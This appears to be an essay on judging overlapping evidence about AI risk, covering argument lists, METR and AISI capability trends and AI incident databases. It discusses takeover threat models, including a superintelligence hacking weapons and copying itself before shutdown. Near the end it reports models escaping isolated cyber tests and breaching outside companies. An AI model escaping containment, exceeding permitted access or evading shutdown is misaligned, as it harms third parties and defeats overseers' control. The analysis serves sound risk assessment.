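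- *Large impacts*: AI will have very large effects on society, and large effects generally bring a greater chance of large risks.
- *Expert opinion*: The people best placed to judge often give human extinction or a similar disempowerment a substantial probability, such as 0.4% to 5%.

In the table, "stated" means that AI Impacts gives the premise in some form. "Assumed" means that the premise does not appear in the argument, but the argument is much weaker without it. The "assumed" entries are judgement calls, and another reader might change a few.

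| Argument | AI systems pursue goals | Their goals conflict with ours | They become far more capable than people | AI is powerful enough to change the world greatly | A future without human control goes badly | Competition prevents caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | stated | stated | stated | assumed | no | assumed |
| Second species | assumed | assumed | stated | assumed | no | assumed |
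| Loss of control via inferiority | no | no | stated | assumed | stated | assumed |
| Loss of control via speed | no | no | no | stated | stated | assumed |
| Human non-alignment | no | no | no | stated | no | no |
| Catastrophic tools | no | no | no | stated | no | no |
| Powerful black boxes | no | no | no | stated | no | assumed |
| Multi-agent dynamics | no | no | no | assumed | no | stated |
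| Large impacts | no | no | no | stated | no | no |
| Expert opinion | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The row for expert opinion has question marks because that argument depends on whatever persuaded the experts, which may include several of the other nine arguments.

The competent-agents and second-species arguments both fail if AI systems do not pursue goals, or if their goals fit well with ours. If AI will not become far more capable than people, those two arguments fail and so does the argument from inferiority. If competition does not prevent caution, only the multi-agent argument fails outright. Five others are weakened, because they need some explanation of why people would build or rely on dangerous systems instead of waiting. Competition is not the only possible explanation, since developers might also fail to notice the danger.

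All nine arguments with known premises depend on AI being powerful enough to change the world greatly. Someone who expects AI's effects to be about as large as those of the spreadsheet has a reason to reject all nine and to think the experts are mistaken.

If a premise is false, the arguments that do not rely on it may support a different claim from the arguments that do. The arguments from human non-alignment and catastrophic tools do not require AI systems to have goals, but they concern harm that people do with AI, so neither supports Carlsmith's claim about AI systems that seek power. The black-box argument does not require goals either, but AI Impacts offers the counterargument that a more dangerous technology need not be dangerous enough to threaten humanity.

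The columns are not fully separate either. Someone who expects AI systems to share our goals has less reason to think that a future without human control would go badly. Good news about AI goals therefore weakens the two loss-of-control arguments, although neither includes a claim about goals. But it strengthens the argument from human non-alignment, because an AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to an owner with terrible plans.

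On this reading, the ten arguments describe about three routes to catastrophe. In the first, AI systems overpower people whose goals conflict with theirs (competent agents and second species). In the second, people lose control even though no system opposes them (inferiority and speed). In the third, people use AI to cause the catastrophe themselves (human non-alignment and catastrophic tools). Black boxes, competition and large impacts are general reasons to think these routes more likely, and expert opinion is a judgement about all of them.

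AI Impacts notes that the ten arguments often do not point to separate scenarios or use separate evidence, and that some describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts. The arguments also share supporters. For eight of the ten, AI Impacts names people who have discussed the argument favourably. These lists have 20 entries but only 13 different people, five of whom account for 12 of the entries.

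In an online discussion of the list, one commenter proposed asking readers what probability of catastrophe they would give if they had seen only one of the arguments. The commenter preferred this to asking for each argument's likelihood ratio, arguing that the ratios are not conditionally independent. That worry is reasonable, since the ten arguments share many premises, but the same problem arises when the answers to the proposed question are combined. If the competent-agents and second-species arguments would each lead a newcomer to a probability of 10%, the probability she should give after seeing both depends on how much they overlap.

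### Merging arguments from hundreds of conversations

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, did a similar audit on a much larger scale. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and company heads. Of the 1,943 conclusions they extracted about the risks and effects of AI, only 6.1% drew on more than one chain of reasoning. A listener who wants parallel support for a claim about AI therefore mostly has to combine arguments from many speakers, and has to check whether those speakers relied on the same premises.

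This is hard to do just by listening. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated, which the models then supplied. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left about a third of their causal premises implicit. The usual wording of the second-species argument also omits a premise, that AI systems would have goals in conflict with ours.

The models also merged chains that relied on the same causal mechanism. On existential risk, this left 32 pessimistic mechanisms and 38 optimistic ones. These totals are probably too high. One pessimistic mechanism is that technology outpaces human control (11 chains), and another is that AI progress outpaces safety and foresight (9 chains). Both rest on the premise that capability grows faster than people's ability to manage it, so a stricter reader would merge them. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200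 extracted chains without reservation, but they did not check the merging.

Koçak and colleagues also apply the test of denying a premise to disagreements. They call a disagreement derivative if settling another one would make it disappear, and a root otherwise. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that gradual development and countermeasures will keep catastrophic risks manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models identified seven points of disagreement between them. Four of these would disappear if the two men agreed on a fifth, whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The other two roots are whether a large population of well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies here.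 On both, Yampolskiy relies on the premise that an existential failure allows no second chance. Scoring the debate point by point would therefore count LeCun's gradualism five times and Yampolskiy's premise twice.

### The same audit for arguments against the risk

Sceptical arguments overlap just as much. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes three that are common in the press and writes them out as numbered premises.

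According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does now by increasing hype, letting technology executives dominate policy, and turning companies and politicians towards future problems. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this, since interest in current harms seems to have held steady or grown. Even if the argument were sound, it would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, because talk of a danger can be a distraction whether or not the danger is real.

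The argument from human frailty is that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice and poor regulation, and that we need not spend much on studying AI takeover because we have good reasons to reduce these failings anyway. The conclusion is mainly about spending, and its proponents accept that AI combined with human error could be extremely dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues add that the argument becomes trivial if every harmful decision counts as a human failing, and that people might need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

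The checkpoints argument bears more directly on the probability of catastrophe. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each of these five points, but the last four come after the system exists and all rely on the premise that people can still contain something far cleverer than they are. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, persuade people to help it, and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down. If they are right, the last four checkpoints fail together. The first, not building the system, requires people to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do this, and point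 out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

The frailty and checkpoints arguments also share a premise, that people will correct their own conduct in time. This is nearly the opposite of the premise in the table's last column, that competition prevents caution. New evidence that AI companies are racing would therefore weaken these two arguments against the risk and strengthen up to six of the arguments for it. An assessor who entered that evidence separately for each argument would count it up to eight times.

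Grace (2022) gives a better-developed set of objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She reduces the usual case to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad for people, and a world with many such systems will then probably go badly. She raises two objections to the first step, four to the second, nine to the third, and one to the argument as a whole. The case needs all three steps, so a successful objection to any one of them would undermine it, and objections to different steps give a sceptic some diversity of argument.

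Objections to the same step are less separate. Three of Grace's four objections to the second step amount to one argument: small differences between AI goals and human goals may be harmless, the differences may in fact be small, and human values may survive slight changes better than many people fear. The first and third are about how large a gap people could tolerate, and the second is about how large the gap will be. Neither point is reassuring without the other. The argument also assumes that training works roughly as intended, and Grace allows that a system which only pretended to share our goals could have almost any goals. Her fourth objection, that AI systems may care only about the near future and so have little reason to take over the world, would still stand if training failed in this way.

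Many of the objections to the third step depend on AI being only moderately better than people. For example, Grace argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and institutions rather than individual intelligence, that people with good software tools may nearly keep pace with AI agents, and that employers will avoid AI agents they cannot trust. These are reasonable points about superhuman systems as she defines them, which are somewhat more capable than the most capable human. If the gap became enormous, most of these objections would weaken at the same time.

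Grace's objection to the whole argument is that it would also prove that corporations will destroy humanity, since they pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual. One could reply that corporations consist of people, or are less intelligent or less coherent than an AI system would be, but Grace answers that the argument should then mention these differences. AI Impacts lists the same objection against the competent-agents argument, but this is not independent support for it, because Grace wrote her essay as a step towards AI Impacts' pages on the subject. The point that elephants do not rule over insects also appears in both sources.

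Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

People disagree about how much confidence a collection of imperfect arguments can justify. Jonah Sinick, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, once tried to settle hard questions by finding a single relatively strong argument. He used this approach to decide whether donors should fund work on reducing AI risk, but his answer kept changing as he learned more. He noticed that people with more stable and accurate views often relied on many weak arguments, and he came to think that several weak arguments could justify confidence if they were largely independent.

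Sinick's example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a person's expected earnings. He gives six arguments for it, including that graduates in such subjects earn more, that well-paid jobs in finance and software need quantitative skills, and that conventional wisdom supports it. Each argument has a plausible counterargument. If each counterargument independently has a 50% chance of defeating its target, the chance that all six counterarguments succeed is about 1.6%. Sinick allows for some dependence and puts his confidence in the claim at about 90%.

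The 1.6% is the chance that every argument fails, not the chance that the claim is false. The claim could be false even if one weak argument for it survives. The figure also assumes that the arguments are independent, and would be 27% with the strong common factor from the earlier examples. Some of Sinick's arguments depend on each other. His first is that these graduates earn more, and he suspects that the conventional wisdom, another of his arguments, rests on those earnings. His sixth is that none of his clever, contrarian friends have challenged the conventional wisdom. If the graduates earn more only because they were already more able, all three arguments become much weaker.

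Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, drew a related contrast in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014), where he mentions that Sinick's idea overlaps with his own. In sequence thinking, a person puts every consideration into a single model, makes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever follows. Carlsmith's chain of premises has this form. In cluster thinking, a person considers a question from several perspectives, works out what each one implies, and limits how much an uncertain perspective can affect the decision, however extreme its conclusion.

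Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make it slightly more likely that humanity eventually settles space. A sequence thinker estimates the value of each, then reduces her estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn to allow for various doubts. These reductions together divide the estimate by 8,000, but it is still higher than the estimate for the vaccine charity because the model includes so many future lives. A cluster thinker treats this calculation as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour. He weighs it against several points he is more confident in, such as expert opinion and the track record of similar charities, and chooses the vaccines.

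Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions mainly because one missing or badly estimated part can ruin a long calculation. But he thinks sequence thinking is better for discovering new ideas, exposing assumptions and understanding a subject deeply, and he believes the world needs more of it. He claims only that cluster thinking leads to better decisions. Someone can use it to choose between charities without settling on a probability, so it gives limited help to anyone who wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is.

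These approaches differ in how much independence they require. Sinick's calculation requires the arguments to fail independently. Sequence thinking can handle dependence, because each probability in the model can take account of the others, but the model must include everything important. Cluster thinking requires truly different perspectives, and Karnofsky recommends asking whether arguments that use "substantially different mental models" reach the same conclusion. Limiting the weight of each argument protects against repetition only if the assessor first merges the arguments that overlap. Otherwise, even if she allows no uncertain argument to multiply the odds by more than 2, ten wordings of the same argument can multiply them by 1,024.

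### Arguments as a selected sample

Sinick's critics also objected that anyone can find weak arguments for a position they already favour. Suppose a campaigner can produce ten weak arguments for any position a client pays her to defend. She would produce ten whether the position was true or false, so the number of arguments has a likelihood ratio of 1, though the arguments may still contain useful facts. The problem is milder for honest people, but someone whose friends all share one view will still hear dozens of weak arguments for it and few against. One critic suggested that such a person would do better to compare only the strongest argument on each side.

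Sinick replied that he had meant people to list the weak arguments on both sides and compare them, not to pick a side and collect arguments for it. When the stakes are high, he said, they should also ask people who hold the opposite view for arguments. He expects a true claim to have more and stronger arguments for it than against it. He also recommended asking what the world would look like if a claim were true, writing down four to eight independent predictions, and checking them.

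Sinick defended his example about earnings by adding that readers had offered no new arguments against it. One critic doubted that this meant much, because the number of arguments a person finds may depend more on his beliefs than on the truth. Sinick's readers may have shared his view, which could also explain why they offered no new arguments. Sinick accepted that selection and hidden dependence were serious problems, and gave his own example of an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, his colleagues recommend it, he finds the project promising, and impressive people are joining the field. A bubble in the sector would explain all four reasons. Sinick finally concluded that people should use many weak arguments together with a single careful one, which is close to Karnofsky's position.

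We can learn very little from the number of arguments in the debate about AI. Koçak and colleagues found dozens of mechanisms on each side among the guests of a single podcast. Swoboda and colleagues observe that scholars have developed the case for existential risk at length, while the criticism appears mostly in newspapers, interviews and blogs. Someone who searched only academic journals would therefore get a lopsided sample. Swoboda and colleagues chose their three sceptical arguments for popularity rather than strength, and one of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, so a reader who wants the best sceptical case may need to look beyond their paper.

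An assessor can reduce these problems by deciding before she starts to spend the same time on each side, look in the same kinds of places, and ask at least one committed person on each side which arguments they consider strongest. If she spends an hour looking for objections and a week looking for supporting arguments, the lengths of the two lists will mostly reflect how long she searched.

Next, she should write out the premises of each argument and try to describe a realistic situation in which one argument fails but another still holds. If she can, she should keep both and note any premise they share; otherwise, they differ only in wording and she should merge them into one entry. The arguments about catastrophic tools and human non-alignment pass this test, because AI could help terrorists build a weapon without giving any government or company lasting power over everyone else.

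She should also record who first made each argument, where she read it, and whether its author drew on another entry. Part of such a record might look like this.

| Entry after merging | Wordings it replaces | Premise to watch | How the assessor found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with conflicting goals overpower people | Competent non-aligned agents; second species | AI systems pursue goals | AI Impacts, which names Bostrom as a supporter of both |
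| People can contain a superintelligence | The four later checkpoints | People can outmanoeuvre something far cleverer than they are | Press articles, through Swoboda and colleagues |
| AI goals will be close enough to ours | Three of Grace's objections to the second step | Training works roughly as intended | Grace |
| The argument would also condemn corporations | Grace's version; AI Impacts' version | Corporations resemble AI systems in the ways that matter | Grace, whose essay prepared the ground for AI Impacts' pages |

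The last column is useful if the assessor later discovers that many of her entries share a source. If half of them come from one reading list or one circle of friends, she can search elsewhere for arguments missing from that source.

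## Capability trends that rest on the same measurements

Recording where each entry came from is as useful for numbers as for arguments. In 2026 a government institute, a forecasting group and an AI company all stated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months, and news outlets repeated the figure. Most of these statements trace back to one collection of tasks and timings belonging to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

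### What METR measures

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced a measure called the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, and when it succeeds it usually finishes several times faster. The researchers estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

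According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

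Here h is the 50% horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t equals h. β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is a little over one hour.

Long tasks are scarce in METR's collection, which grew from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The estimates for the best models are therefore very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

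The January release also gave three doubling times, which differ only in the period they cover.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

An online post, *METR Time Horizons*, used the same release to claim that horizons now grow tenfold each year. Someone who read in different places that horizons double every seven months, double every three months and grow tenfold each year might think that three studies found rapid growth.

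The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old collection and 131 days with the new one. Most of the tasks are in both collections, but switching to the new one lowered two estimates for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for the company's GPT-5 by 55%.

### Tracing the four-month claims

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published two doubling times, only one of which comes from new measurements. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the horizon on AISI's own cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. A footnote shows that AISI calculated the 4.2-month figure itself by fitting a trend to METR's 80% horizons.

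News coverage left out the difference. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* credits the 4.2-month figure to METR, so a reader who saw both articles could think that METR and AISI had each found it. IoT Insider reported only that officials say AI capability doubles roughly every four months, without giving the source or the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes a four-month doubling to METR's original chart, although the 2025 paper gave seven months.

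The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, also relies on METR. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's trend would add no tasks or timings to METR's data, whether the group fitted it or copied it from someone else.

The source of Anthropic's four-month figure is less clear. The company has its own index of test scores, but those scores cannot show how long a task would take a person unless someone has timed people. Unless Anthropic did this on its own tasks, the figure probably also comes from METR's data, and an assessor should treat it that way until Anthropic publishes separate timings.

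The claims form a small tree:

- METR's tasks, human timings and results
  - METR's doubling times of 88.6 to 196.5 days
    - Growth of ten times a year (*METR Time Horizons*)
  - AISI's refit, 4.2 months
    - Help Net Security's report of the 4.2 months
  - The AI Futures Project, about four months
  - Anthropic, about four months (probably)
- AISI's cybersecurity tasks, human timings and results
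  - AISI's own doubling time, 4.7 months
- Source unknown
  - IoT Insider's "roughly every four months"

The tree has two known roots, so an assessor who listed every claim separately would count METR's measurements at least four times.

### How one error spreads

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20% and changed older ones less.

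The error was larger at one end of the series, so it affected the growth rate as well as the values. METR's January estimates were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If the correction took the full 20% off the second value and nothing off the first, the second would fall to 256 minutes and the doubling time would rise to 4.3 months. Extended for two years, the uncorrected trend would give a forecast about 2.3 times the corrected one. A trend fitted to many models would change less, but every claim based on the uncorrected series has an error in the same direction.

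The January doubling times and the tenfold claim came before the correction. AISI's refit probably used corrected values, because AISI also calculated a version that includes a model METR added in May, which gave a doubling time of 4 months. The mistake could not affect AISI's own cybersecurity result, which is a good practical reason to keep the two branches of the tree separate.

METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. When METR counted it as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than the real ones. The occasional failures had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

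Other people have since checked METR's calculations. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic timing error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. But if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the growth rate could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

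Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in the 228 tasks. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This difference may exaggerate progress in the years after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. It cannot explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already above 30 minutes.

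Both reanalyses used METR's tasks. They give good reasons to trust the finding of rapid growth on those tasks, but no reason to think the tasks resemble real work.

### Trends from other instruments

AISI's cybersecurity tasks provide a second measurement, with different tasks and human timings. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It also limited how much text each model could process, to keep results comparable over time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But AISI's collection has the same shortage of long tasks as METR's, and only six tasks are eight hours or longer. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, completed all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nearly as well. AISI could not tell whether these two models belonged to a new, faster trend.

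AISI also runs two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. These results make it less likely that success on the short tasks was an artefact of their format, but two ranges are too few to estimate a doubling time.

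The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the AI research institute Epoch AI, covers a wider range of skills by combining each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam writes that scores on the index have risen steadily for years, and describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If the highest score rose by 14 points a year, that rule would imply that task lengths double every 4.3 months, close to AISI's 4.2.

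Such a match would be mostly circular confirmation, because the five-point rule comes from comparing index scores with METR's horizons for the same models. METR's growth rate is therefore already part of the conversion. The index is separate evidence that AI systems are improving on many benchmarks, but it cannot independently confirm how quickly task lengths double. The same problem affects an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam reports that Todd converted scores on Anthropic's index into task lengths to get this figure.

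Double-counting of this kind also occurs in ordinary debate. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes a critic who supports a forecast of very rapid progress by citing METR, ECI and RE-Bench as separate metrics. RE-Bench is a set of AI research problems, five of which are also in METR's collection. These five account for almost all of the gap between Opus 4.6's results with and without the public tasks. A model that does unusually well on RE-Bench can therefore score higher on two of the critic's three metrics.

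A November 2026 report from METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also relies on Anthropic's index. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the increase on the index as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's range for the true speed-up as 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

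Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found informative. The report still changed many forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi treats new predictions from the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Paul Christiano as responses to the report, so those predictions are not further evidence of the acceleration.

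### What the instruments still share

Even measurements with different origins use many of the same AI systems. METR's January release covered 14 models, and AISI also fits its trends to a small number of models. If a company releases one exceptional model, METR's and AISI's trends both jump because of that single release.

Scores on different tests also rise together. If a model's time horizon can be predicted fairly well from its index score, measuring the horizon adds much less than independent evidence would. The correlation may come partly from a general ability that helps with every test, but it also comes partly from time, since almost any two quantities that rose between 2023 and 2026 will be correlated. Comparing models released around the same date would be a better test of whether the tests measure the same thing.

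Results for Mythos Preview suggest that the measurements behind these trends do not overlap completely. The model did much better than AISI's earlier trends predicted, but Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites a graph by Naam in which it was close to the existing trend on ECI. Its jump may have been largest in software and cybersecurity, and an uneven jump is more informative than one in which all the measures moved together.

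Scores on different benchmarks also depend on the same training. Companies have made rapid gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best where software can check them. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that software can check. A developer can therefore raise scores on several benchmarks without seeing their questions, and the gains may not extend to work that is harder to check. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR's original collection had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, on topics that anyone could look up. A company that trained on similar problems could have raised its score even by accident.

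The tests also leave out much of the messiness of real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier ones. AISI's ranges are small, undefended networks, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. If performance on tidy tasks turned out to be a poor predictor of performance elsewhere, all of these trends would matter much less at once.

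### Results from real work

Several companies have begun publishing results from tasks their own employees gave to AI systems. From these results, Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's task lengths are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one.

The comparison is not exact because METR's timings come from people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. Naam also argues that the OpenAI horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predicted. This argument is harder to dismiss because a constant difference between experts and newcomers would not affect the growth rate. But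 employees may give better models harder and vaguer work, in which case the measured horizon would grow more slowly than the models' ability.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) mentions that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular coding benchmark. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%, though those models are now far out of date.

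METR has also tested AI agents on a problem that people had worked on for a long time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the problem, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed costs people about $2,500. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%.

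The newest results are mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that exponential growth continued on some of the tasks that software can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models had still improved at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest.

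These results are consistent with growing AI capability, but they make it much less certain how far benchmark gains carry over to other work. They are also more independent of METR's time horizon than another refit would be, because they use different tasks and different standards of success.

### From capability to harm

A capability trend can be evidence that AI systems are improving quickly at certain kinds of task. If we also assume that the improvement will continue and extend to less tidy work, the trend supports the first premise of Carlsmith's chain, but hardly any of the later ones.

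Even a more modest claim, such as that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks, requires premises beyond AISI's results. The models would have to succeed against networks with active defenders, people who want to cause damage would need access to the models, and defenders would have to gain less from AI than attackers do. AISI notes that defenders have already used recent models to make significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. The same rise in capability could therefore reduce the damage if defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

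## Incidents and experiments with common causes

People usually use incident records and experiments on deceptive or power-seeking behaviour to judge whether capable AI systems will do harm that nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026, the news included breaches by models from four developers, 19 unsanctioned actions in one set of tests, and about 700 AI agents joining a single attack. Such counts are easy to misread, because how many separate observations they represent depends on what caused the events and on the claim the counts are used to support.

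### How reports become incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is an event that one or more reports describe. In 2024 the archive held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Counting each report as a separate incident would therefore have given a total about four times too high.

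Editors must use judgement when grouping reports. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to attach a later article, lawsuit or recall to the original incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the archive should show one incident with two reports. But a broad campaign and a single event within it can each have a record, so the total may count the same harm twice. Editors also merge duplicate entries for companies and products, which can change a company's incident count even though nothing new has happened.

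The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software for most of this sorting, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models discard unrelated groups and label the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could have. Another model then compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

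The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A story that returns to the news after a month can therefore raise the total. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the change. The current rate is also unclear, because the same page gives about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

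Press attention affects each theme's share of reported cases as well as the total. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the OECD's data to track the share of coverage given to each of 14 themes. Twenty privacy cases make up 20% of 100 reports but only 10% of 200, so a theme's share can fall while its number of cases stays the same. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in the AIID. They also warn against treating counts as safety rates without a measure of how much people use each system. The AIID and the OECD both depend heavily on the press, so rises in their counts are not independent signs of growing harm.

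The archive is even less useful as evidence of safety. AIID editors usually leave out events that a built-in safeguard stopped and mistakes that happened only in testing. This makes sense for an archive of harm, but nobody can use it to estimate how often safeguards work.

### Four developers and one contractor

Companies' disclosure decisions can change an incident count just as much. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and had found three breaches among 141,006 test runs by the next day, and that Anthropic announced them on 30 July. Two of the three affected organisations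 had not noticed anything.

In August Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs, and among these it found a fourth breach, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's count had gone from zero to four because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search.

All four breaches happened in tests built by one contractor, the security company Irregular. The model was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in Irregular's tests. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed that the four companies' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Google did not announce its breaches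 until September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought the breaches warranted public disclosure because they did the hacked companies no harm.

These disclosures came between July and September, but Google's breaches dated from May and Anthropic's went back to January. Plotting the disclosures by date would make the problem look as if it spread from company to company over the summer.

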